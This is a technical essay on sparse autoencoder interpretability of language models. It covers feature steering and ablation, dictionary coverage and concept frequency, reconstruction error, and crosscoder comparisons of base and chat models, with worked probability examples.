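Templeton and colleagues steered the code error feature in both directions. With the feature set to three times its maximum, the model responded to a correct addition function by inventing a message that Python couldn't add two integers. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a faulty function, which is what the code would have produced without its misspelt variable. When the prompt also contained the start of a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

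A ReLU feature is zero when inactive and never negative, so setting it to a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, further than turning the feature off would. Setting the feature to zero on the faulty code would better test whether the model depends on it to detect the bug.

The researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature higher still, to ten times its maximum, and the model identified itself as the bridge. Reading about the bridge doesn't normally make a model do this, so the exaggerated value probably caused the behaviour. The result supports the feature's name, because the researchers had named the feature from text that activated it and then saw a related effect in a conversation where it had been inactive. But the experiment doesn't show how the feature's weak activation on Alcatraz affects the model.

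Effects don't always grow with strength either. *WriteSAE* (2026) reports that doubling the strength of a group of sentence-boundary features reduced the number of line breaks in a model's output from 16.8 to 12.7. At five times their normal strength the number fell to 11.2, but at ten times it rose back towards 16.8. *ScopeSAE* (2026) warns that beyond a certain strength, general damage to the output overwhelms the intended effect.

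Even a smooth effect at high strength is compatible with very different uses of weak activations. Suppose later layers could respond to a feature of strength $f$ in one of three ways. The table gives the size of the response that ablation would remove:

| Response of later layers | $f=0.5$ | $f=3$ | $f=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: $f$ | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Nothing below 2: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f-2)$ | 0 | 1 | 8 |
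| Levels off at 1: $\min(f,1)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Steering the feature to 10 would produce an effect in all three cases. In the second, activations below 2 have no effect, so the boundary the model uses is much narrower than the set of inputs that activate the feature. In the third, an activation of 0.5 already has half the maximum effect, so dismissing weak activations would be a mistake.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

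A feature can also respond to one concept in the input and promote a different one in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two descriptions fit together, since the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but an analyst who had only one of them would not arrive at the other.

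Most automatic descriptions of a feature are based on the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with two kinds of description based on outputs. For the first, they applied the model's final step to the feature's decoder direction to get a score for every token, and listed the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For the second, they amplified the feature on random prompts and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. A language model then turned each list into a description.

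The descriptions were tested by steering three features and asking another language model which of the three sets of outputs matched a given description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, input-based descriptions were right 49% of the time, and the two output-based kinds were right 57% and 55% of the time. Input-based descriptions were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining the methods worked best on both tests.

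Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on these two roles in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promoted most. The feature's input score was the share of the tokens activating it most strongly that were on this list. Its output score measured how much amplifying the feature promoted the listed tokens in the model's prediction. Features rarely scored highly on both. High input scores typically appeared in early layers and high output scores in later ones.

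One early feature fired on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A later feature had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. Such a feature may fire when the model is about to mention hair. If so, the passages that activate it would be a poor guide to what the model treats as hair.

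But the model may still use a feature that has a low output score. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, perhaps because they influence later computation without directly making particular words more likely. The addition feature comes from a middle layer and could easily work this way, since the right answer depends on the numbers in the code.

### Steering against simple baselines

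If steering worked better with SAE features than with other methods, that might suggest that the features match the model's own units. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found the opposite. Arad and colleagues argued that this was partly because it used poorly chosen features, and repeated the test with features selected by output score. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B on 500 concepts, where higher is better:

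| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the model) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the new test, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the new test, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

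Selection brought SAE features much closer to LoRA's performance. At layer 31, however, most of the improvement over AxBench appeared without selection, so some other difference between the two tests must explain that part. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also got close to LoRA's performance, using labelled data to select and describe features.

Prompting still did best by a wide margin. But the ranking matters less for questions about boundaries, because a prompt can steer a model very well without identifying any internal boundary, and a feature can steer well even if its encoder misses half the concept.

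### The missing test

To find out where the model stops using a feature, the analyst would have to ablate it at each level of natural activation. She could group passages of ordinary text by how strongly the bridge feature fires, from barely above zero to its maximum. In each group she would set the feature to zero and measure a relevant effect, such as the change in the model's accuracy on questions about the structure in the passage.

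Removing a weak activation changes the model's state less than removing a strong one, so she would also need a control. For each passage, she could move the model's state by the same distance in a random direction. If removing the feature affects the answer more than the random move does when the feature is above 20% of its maximum, but not when it is below, then the model probably stops using the feature for this task near 20%. Below that level, the feature might still fire on viaducts without affecting the answer.

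Some recent experiments come close to this test. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. They set each feature to zero or to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. Answers rarely flipped, and the direction of the effect changed with the prompt's format and the order of the options. But in each setting they tested a feature on only the ten or fewer examples where it was most active, so they left out weak activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) has the same limitation, since it measures response curves on the 64 driving scenes that activate each feature most.

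*SALVE* (2025) gradually suppresses a feature in an image classifier and finds that the point where the classifier stops recognising a class differs between classes. However, if a strong church feature is turned down, for example, the image still contains everything else that made it look like a church, so this test isn't equivalent to using an image that activates the feature weakly to begin with.

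In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it naturally fired in Gemma 2 2B. They mainly tested whether the effects pointed in a consistent direction, rather than how they varied with the feature's strength. On a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels from the prompt, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing similar random sets reduced it only to 94%. Yet of 239 features they selected for tasks of this general kind, only three had a consistent effect on the scores for the next token. This makes sense because a feature that helps to copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The analyst should therefore measure whether the model's answers get worse, since looking only for a lower score for the word "bridge" could miss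 the feature's role.

A lack of effect would also be hard to interpret if other features carry the same information. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. Ablating one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 on prompts with that name and had almost no effect on other prompts. But when fifteen of them were ablated together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts, so it used these features but didn't need them to get most prompts right. Before concluding that a weak activation is unused, the analyst should also try ablating related features together.

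Ablation also can't show whether the model treats the ten missed bridge passages as bridges, because the feature is already inactive on them and setting it to zero changes nothing. For those passages, she could instead remove the dense probe's direction from the activation, an approach called amnesic probing that Tiwari and colleagues trace to Elazar and colleagues (2021). If the model's answers about bridges then get worse, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the model is probably using bridge information where the feature is inactive.

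## If no feature is found, is the concept missing from the model?

Suppose the analyst had searched the whole dictionary and found no bridge feature. Whether she could conclude that the model has no concept of a bridge depends on the dictionary's coverage, which is the share of the model's known concepts that have a dedicated feature in the dictionary. If coverage is low, a search will often fail even when the model has the concept.

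*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early critique of the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, explains that coverage is separate from precision. It questions how likely an SAE is to find an important feature at all. Every feature in a dictionary could have perfect precision while most of the features a researcher wants are missing.

### The London boroughs

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for features corresponding to concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet plainly had. They gave the model a short phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described each of the five features that fired most strongly, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as what mattered most. The description "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail,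 but it would just pass if "especially" replaced "such as".

A concept can be present in a model even when a search finds no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but a search of the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so the search found no feature for roughly 13 that the model could name.

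The 60% depends on the search as well as the dictionary. A borough's feature would count as missing if it was only the sixth strongest on the last token, or if its automatic description was poor. The Italian places feature would have failed this test because its automatic description was about scientific authors. But a feature for only one part of a borough would count as a success.

### The frequency rule

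Whether a concept had a feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had one, while those that appeared rarely did not. Templeton and colleagues tested this on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The counts are imperfect because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

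In all four categories, the chance that a concept had a feature rose with the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | A concept has an even chance of a feature at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
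| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but so many of them are dead that it represents concepts only about 11 times rarer. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

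A simple model by Michaud and colleagues shows why frequency would matter this much. Suppose each concept is either absent or present at strength 1. When a concept occurs without a feature, the SAE pays 1 in reconstruction error, and when it has a feature, the SAE pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, giving it a feature lowers the average loss by

$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

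An SAE with $N$ features therefore works best when they represent the $N$ most common concepts. Suppose that concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $n$th most common concept is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept with a feature then has frequency $p_1/N$, where $p_1$ is the frequency of the most common concept. This is slightly below $1/N$ if the most common concept occurs on nearly every token. Templeton and colleagues only speculate about the link with Zipf's law, and the real curve is more gradual than the sharp cutoff in this simplified account.

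The count of live features is a little unreliable for rare concepts. Among features that fire on average once in 100 million tokens, about 90% would not fire in a sample of 10 million, so they would count as dead even if they worked perfectly.

Later training methods leave fewer features dead. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), up to 90% of features die in very wide dictionaries without countermeasures, but Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The GPT-4 dictionary may not cover more concepts, though, because a live feature need not correspond to any concept in the model.

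### Tests where the concepts are known

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that researchers can only partly test a dictionary's coverage, because there is no agreed list of the concepts in a natural language model. With artificial data, they can write the list themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features, enough for one per direction, and a target of 20 active features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the simpler version of the test. When some directions were much more common than others, every design found only the most common ones.

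In its simplest form, the frequency rule implies that rare concepts have no features because the dictionary is too small. Here the SAEs missed rare directions even though they had enough features for all of them, so the rule looks optimistic as a general guide.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has a feature for each of the model's concepts either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some concepts implied others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the concepts. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest true direction was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many features fired at once.

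### Concepts built from other features

A model can also represent a concept through several broader features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with a feature for places in New York state. It might likewise represent a bridge by combining a feature for structures that carry traffic with a feature for things that cross water. The analyst would find no bridge feature, but the reconstruction could still contain everything the model represents about the bridge.

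*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello. The transcripts list only the moves, but the models predict legal moves so accurately that they almost certainly represent the state of the board. Board games are therefore useful for studying this question, because the contents of the squares provide a ready-made list of concepts.

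An Othello board has 64 squares, each black, white or empty, which makes 192 possible square states. An earlier search for single features that identified one of these states with high precision and recall found 9 at first, and 33 after changes to the training. Dense probes, however, could read 180 of the states. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* proposes testing instead whether the SAE's features together are enough to reconstruct the whole board.

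The two tests can produce very different results. Suppose three features each fire on a different third of the positions in which a certain square is empty, and on nothing else. Each has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so the search for a single good classifier fails. But the square is empty exactly when one of the three fires, so the board can be reconstructed without error.

The same problem can occur when the model stores a concept along a curve. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found that years were split between decade features and last-digit features.

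### Concepts in another layer

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet cover only the model's middle layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so an SAE trained there can pick up what the earlier layers computed but not what later layers add.

Templeton and colleagues believe that large models spread many features across layers, because training does little to confine a feature to one layer. They call this cross-layer superposition and consider it a fundamental problem. If most of a concept's signal is added after the middle layer, the part present at that layer may be too weak for the SAE trained there to learn a feature for it.

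The information can also be at another token, as when Gemma 2 2B moves information about a word's first letter to the position of the answer. The same search could then succeed at one position and fail at another. A failed search at only one layer and one token is evidence only about that part of the model.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The concept may also be at the right layer and token but in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers call this part dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models by trying to predict the error from the original activation. They fitted a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and split the error into two parts:

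$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n}$$

The first part, $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$, is the linear error, which the matrix predicts. The rest, $\mathbf{n}$, is the nonlinear error.

A missing feature should produce linear error. Suppose an activation is $z_b\mathbf{b}+z_r\mathbf{r}$, where the bridge direction $\mathbf{b}$ and the river direction $\mathbf{r}$ have length 1 and are at right angles. If the SAE reconstructs the bridge part perfectly but has no river feature, the error is

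$$z_r\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{r}\,(\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{x})$$

This is a linear function of the activation, so $\mathbf{B}$ can predict all of it.

In the real models, the matrix predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. This can't be explained by shrinkage alone, meaning that the SAEs make every reconstruction slightly too small (by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs). If it could, the linear error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was around 0.5.

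With the number of active features held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed about the same. Since larger dictionaries learn more features, Engels and colleagues infer that the features still missing are mostly in the linear error. They also trained a new SAE on each type of error. The one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences fit the inference but are small, so the nonlinear error could still contain some missing features.

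Training a wider SAE may not help much. Wide SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as narrow ones, and if the measured trends continue, some linear error would remain even in extremely wide dictionaries. What the SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction, adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added.

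If a concept has no feature, the analyst could train separate dense probes on the model's activation, the SAE's reconstruction of it and the reconstruction error. If the probes on the activation and the reconstruction both succeed, the SAE has kept the concept and probably spread it over several features. If the probe on the reconstruction fails but the probe on the error succeeds, the SAE has left the concept out. In both cases the model's activation contains the information.

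### SAEs for rare subjects

Templeton and colleagues think they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expect that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) instead continue training an existing SAE on text about one subject, so that concepts that are rare in general text become common in the training data.

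To build an SAE specialised for physics, researchers started with a 16,384-feature SAE for the first generation of Google's Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection, then trained the SAE further on the retrieved text. To see which concepts it had learned, they listed the ten tokens that each feature promoted most. These lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from an SAE trained further on the whole collection. This is only indirect evidence of coverage, because a feature can promote a word without firing on the concept.

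They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. If $L_1,\dots,L_N$ are the losses on $N$ examples, it is

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{tL_j}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to 0, this is roughly the ordinary average. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the objective is 3.67 at $t=1$ and 4.86 at $t=10$, close to the single worst loss. Training with a larger $t$ therefore penalizes an SAE more heavily for reconstructing a rare concept badly. The resulting dictionaries captured more of the rare tokens, but their features tended to be broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as giving up some precision for recall.

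A second experiment measured what the extra features were good for. A classifier built on Pythia-70M had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed features to do with gender and measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups, such as male nurses:

| SAEs used to find the gender features | Worst-group accuracy |
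|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| General | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of their features | 48.6% |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 78.8% |

A classifier retrained after the features were removed did almost equally well with the full-sized general and specialised SAEs, at 89.0% and 89.5%. The last two rows are more relevant to missing concepts. Cutting the dictionaries left the language model unchanged, so the drop from 76.0% to 48.6% came entirely from lost features. Further training on 8 million tokens of relevant text recovered the whole loss without enlarging the dictionaries.

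Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet's training data or in the SAEs' training data mattered, because the two datasets were very similar. Muhamed and colleagues changed only the SAE's training text, and the features changed with it, so the frequency in the SAE's data must matter at least in part. If retrieval makes a concept 100 times more common in that data, the frequency rule suggests that a dictionary with a hundredth as many live features would be enough to include a feature for it.

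### What a failed search is worth

The effect of a failed search on the analyst's beliefs can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Suppose she is 90% sure beforehand that the model has the concept, and that a model without it would certainly yield no feature. If the coverage is $c$, a search fails with probability $1-c$ when the model does have the concept. After a failed search, the probability that it has the concept is

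$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{no feature})=\frac{0.9\,(1-c)}{0.9\,(1-c)+0.1}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 searches of this kind, the model has the concept in 900 and lacks it in 100.

| Coverage | Failures where the model has the concept | Failures where it lacks the concept | Probability that it has the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| 60% | 360 | 100 | 78% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

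The first Othello search covered 9 of 180 square states, or 5%. At that coverage, a failed search hardly changes her belief that the model has the concept. At the 60% found for the London boroughs, she should still think the model probably has it. Coverage would have to exceed 89% before a failed search made the concept more likely to be absent than present.

Searches through millions of features sometimes turn up a false match for a concept the model lacks. Assuming this never happens makes failed searches look more informative than they are. If it happened for 20 of the 100 missing concepts, only 80 of those searches would fail, and at 60% coverage the probability that the model has a concept despite a failed search would be $360/440$, or 82%.

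Searching more dictionaries helps only if they miss different concepts. After three failed searches at 60% coverage, the probability that the model has the concept would be 37% if the searches failed independently, but it would still be 78%, the same as after one search, if all three dictionaries missed the same concepts. Real dictionaries are probably somewhere in between, since their features vary with the random seed but they all tend to miss rare concepts.

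The analyst also needs a coverage figure for concepts about as rare as the one she is looking for. Rare concepts have lower coverage, and the model is less likely to have learned them. If she starts with a 50% estimate that the model has learned about an obscure footbridge, and coverage for concepts that rare is 10%, a failed search lowers her estimate only to 47%.

For the same reason, she shouldn't use the 60% from London in a search for something like deception, which is much harder to define than a borough. She could instead choose 20 concepts that are about as common and abstract as the one she wants, and check that the model has them by asking it questions about them. If the same search finds features for 12 of the 20, her estimate of the coverage is 60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If she was 90%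 sure before the search that the model has the concept, a failed search would leave her between 64% and 84% sure.

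## What would support the claim that a model lacks a concept?

Failing to find a concept in one dictionary is not enough to show that a model lacks it, because a dictionary can miss many concepts that the model has. The best-studied claims that a model lacks a concept compare two models using a single dictionary. If a feature helps to reconstruct the first model's activations but contributes nothing to the second's, the second model may lack the concept.

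### Features that seemed new in chat models

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations, and researchers want to know which concepts this adds. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a tool for this called the crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of both models together. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined whether its results were reliable.

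Let $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}$ be the two models' activations on the same token at the same layer. The crosscoder uses both to compute a single strength for each feature:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}+\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}+b_j\right)$$

It then reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder direction for each model. Leaving out the constants,

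$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

A crosscoder feature can't fire for one model and stay silent for the other, because both share $f_j$. Any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder directions. If $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length near zero, the feature adds nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that the concept was new in the chat model. Their score is

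$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if its score is at least 0.9, so its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

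### How a shared concept can look absent

The original crosscoder has the usual sparsity penalty on firing strengths, known as an L1 penalty, with the lengths of both decoder directions included:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can produce a chat-only feature for a concept that both models have.

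Complete shrinkage can make a model seem to lack a concept that it represents weakly. Suppose that whenever a feature fires at strength 1, its concept has strength $a$ in a model's activation. In a simplified version with squared error, the loss for a decoder direction of length $d$ is $(a-d)^2+\mu d$. The best length is $a-\mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu=0.4$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If its strength in the base model is 0.15, its direction there has length zero. The feature then gets a perfect score of 1, even though the base model does represent the concept weakly. That weak representation ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

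Latent decoupling can also make a shared concept look chat-only. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models. A single shared feature, firing at strength 1 with two decoder directions of length 1, incurs a penalty of $1+1=2$. A pair of features, one for each model, reconstructs the activations equally well and also incurs a penalty of 2, so the training objective doesn't favor the shared feature. If training produces the pair, one feature looks chat-only even though the other feature in the dictionary represents the same concept in the base model.

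To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat direction and find the scale at which it best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_{x}\left\lVert\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)-\beta\,f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\right\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide, giving $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction errors alone reveals complete shrinkage, and on the reconstructions reveals latent decoupling.

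An intermediate ratio leaves the concept's boundary ambiguous. If a feature fires at strength 1 on 100 passages, and the chat model fully represents the concept on all of them, a ratio of 0.7 could mean that the base model represents the concept at 70% strength on every passage. It could also mean that the base model represents it fully on 70 passages and not at all on the other 30.

### How many features survived

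Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder with one trained by BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature values across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so it doesn't push a short base direction to zero. It also discourages decoupling, since a pair of features takes up two places where a shared feature takes one. The table counts a chat-only feature (or its equivalent for other kinds of further training) as false if its ratio is above 0.6:

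| Further training | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the concepts the base model seemed to lack were present in its activations. The 0.6 cutoff is also lenient. Only 13 features in the L1 crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

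The BatchTopK features also did better in a causal test. Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring features. Near the start of a response, adding the top half of these closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, higher-scoring features didn't have larger effects.

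Some of the surviving features plausibly come from chat training. One activates at 57 on "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model itself. But about 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. The crosscoder compares the models token by token. Suppose the base model represents that a statement is false at the words of the statement, and the chat model also does so at the marker that follows. A feature for false statements at that marker would then look chat-only, even though both models have the concept.

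Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an older one that now fires on different inputs. The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts. In those cases the chat model probably applies an existing concept to other inputs rather than having learned a new one.

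### Missing real differences

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. Minder and colleagues explain that it favours a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested crosscoders on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. BatchTopK crosscoders found features that caused the changed behaviour in only four of the ten, while a design biased towards small differences found them in all ten. That design also produced no distinct group of exclusive features when the models didn't really differ.

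Another crosscoder design reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested it on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The design found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. The extra false positives make the design poorly suited to showing that a model lacks a concept, because each one is a shared concept that is wrongly labeled as missing from one of the models.

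In this design, the researchers set the reserved features' decoder directions to zero in the other model, so those zeros aren't evidence that the other model lacks the concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. If the two models behaved differently, they counted the feature as more exclusive. This is a much better test, though a map fitted to minimise average error may translate rare concepts badly.

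Their examples also show how easy it is to mistake a feature exclusive to one model for a concept missing from the other. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Llama can presumably describe those narratives but seems to lack Qwen's tendency to adopt them.

### A precise concept and a working control

Suppose the analyst suspects that a small model has no concept of a cantilever bridge, whose arms extend from piers and are supported at only one end. She first has to decide what would count as having the concept. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) counts an image classifier as knowing a class if it classifies it accurately, and a language model as knowing a concept if it can complete a sentence such as "a zebra is" or answer questions about zebras. A model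 could meet the language criterion by repeating a dictionary definition, so the analyst might also require it to recognise cantilever bridges from descriptions that don't name them.

The negative examples for a cantilever bridge probe should include arch and suspension bridges, since a test against random text would only detect the concept of a bridge. The training and test sets should also use different bridges. Many passages about cantilever bridges concern the Forth Bridge in Scotland, so if it appeared in both sets, a probe that had learned to recognise Scotland would seem to recognise cantilever bridges.

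Even with a good test set, failing to find a concept is evidence that the model lacks it only if the same method succeeds where it should. Showing this requires two kinds of positive control. One is to search for the same concept in a model known to have it, which checks the passages and labels. The other is to search the original model for concepts that it does have and that are about as rare, which checks that the method works on that model.

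| | Cantilever bridges | Equally rare concepts that both models have |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Fails | Must succeed |
| Comparison model | Must succeed | Must succeed |

*Persistent Representational Misalignment* removed images and captions of certain objects from the data used to train vision-language models. Its small-scale experiments used fewer objects because the small control models, which were trained on the whole dataset, failed to detect most of the others. A failure on those objects would have looked like an effect of the missing data, although small models couldn't recognise them even when nothing was removed.

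The ideal comparison model differs only in its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares a protein model trained without viral data to an unfiltered one. After both models had the same further training on a mixture of data, the unfiltered model's rank correlation was 0.063 higher on viral proteins and 0.010 higher on non-viral proteins, where the confidence interval included zero. The filtered model's deficit is therefore mostly specific to viruses, which a score on viral proteins alone couldn't have shown.

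### Probes that should have succeeded

The analyst should base her claim on dense probes, since classifiers built on SAE features tend to do worse and a feature may be missing only because the dictionary doesn't cover the concept. A linear probe can still fail when the information is present. In the earlier example with three clusters on a line, it can't separate the two outer clusters from the middle one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the most similar training examples, separates them easily. Kantamneni and colleagues ran baselines on raw activations that included nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and the analyst could use the same set.

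A flexible classifier can also learn the concept from the labels, even if the model's activations contain only simpler features from which the concept can be computed. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the model has the concept than a linear probe's success would be, but its failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. Control tasks with arbitrary labels help show how much the classifier can learn by itself.

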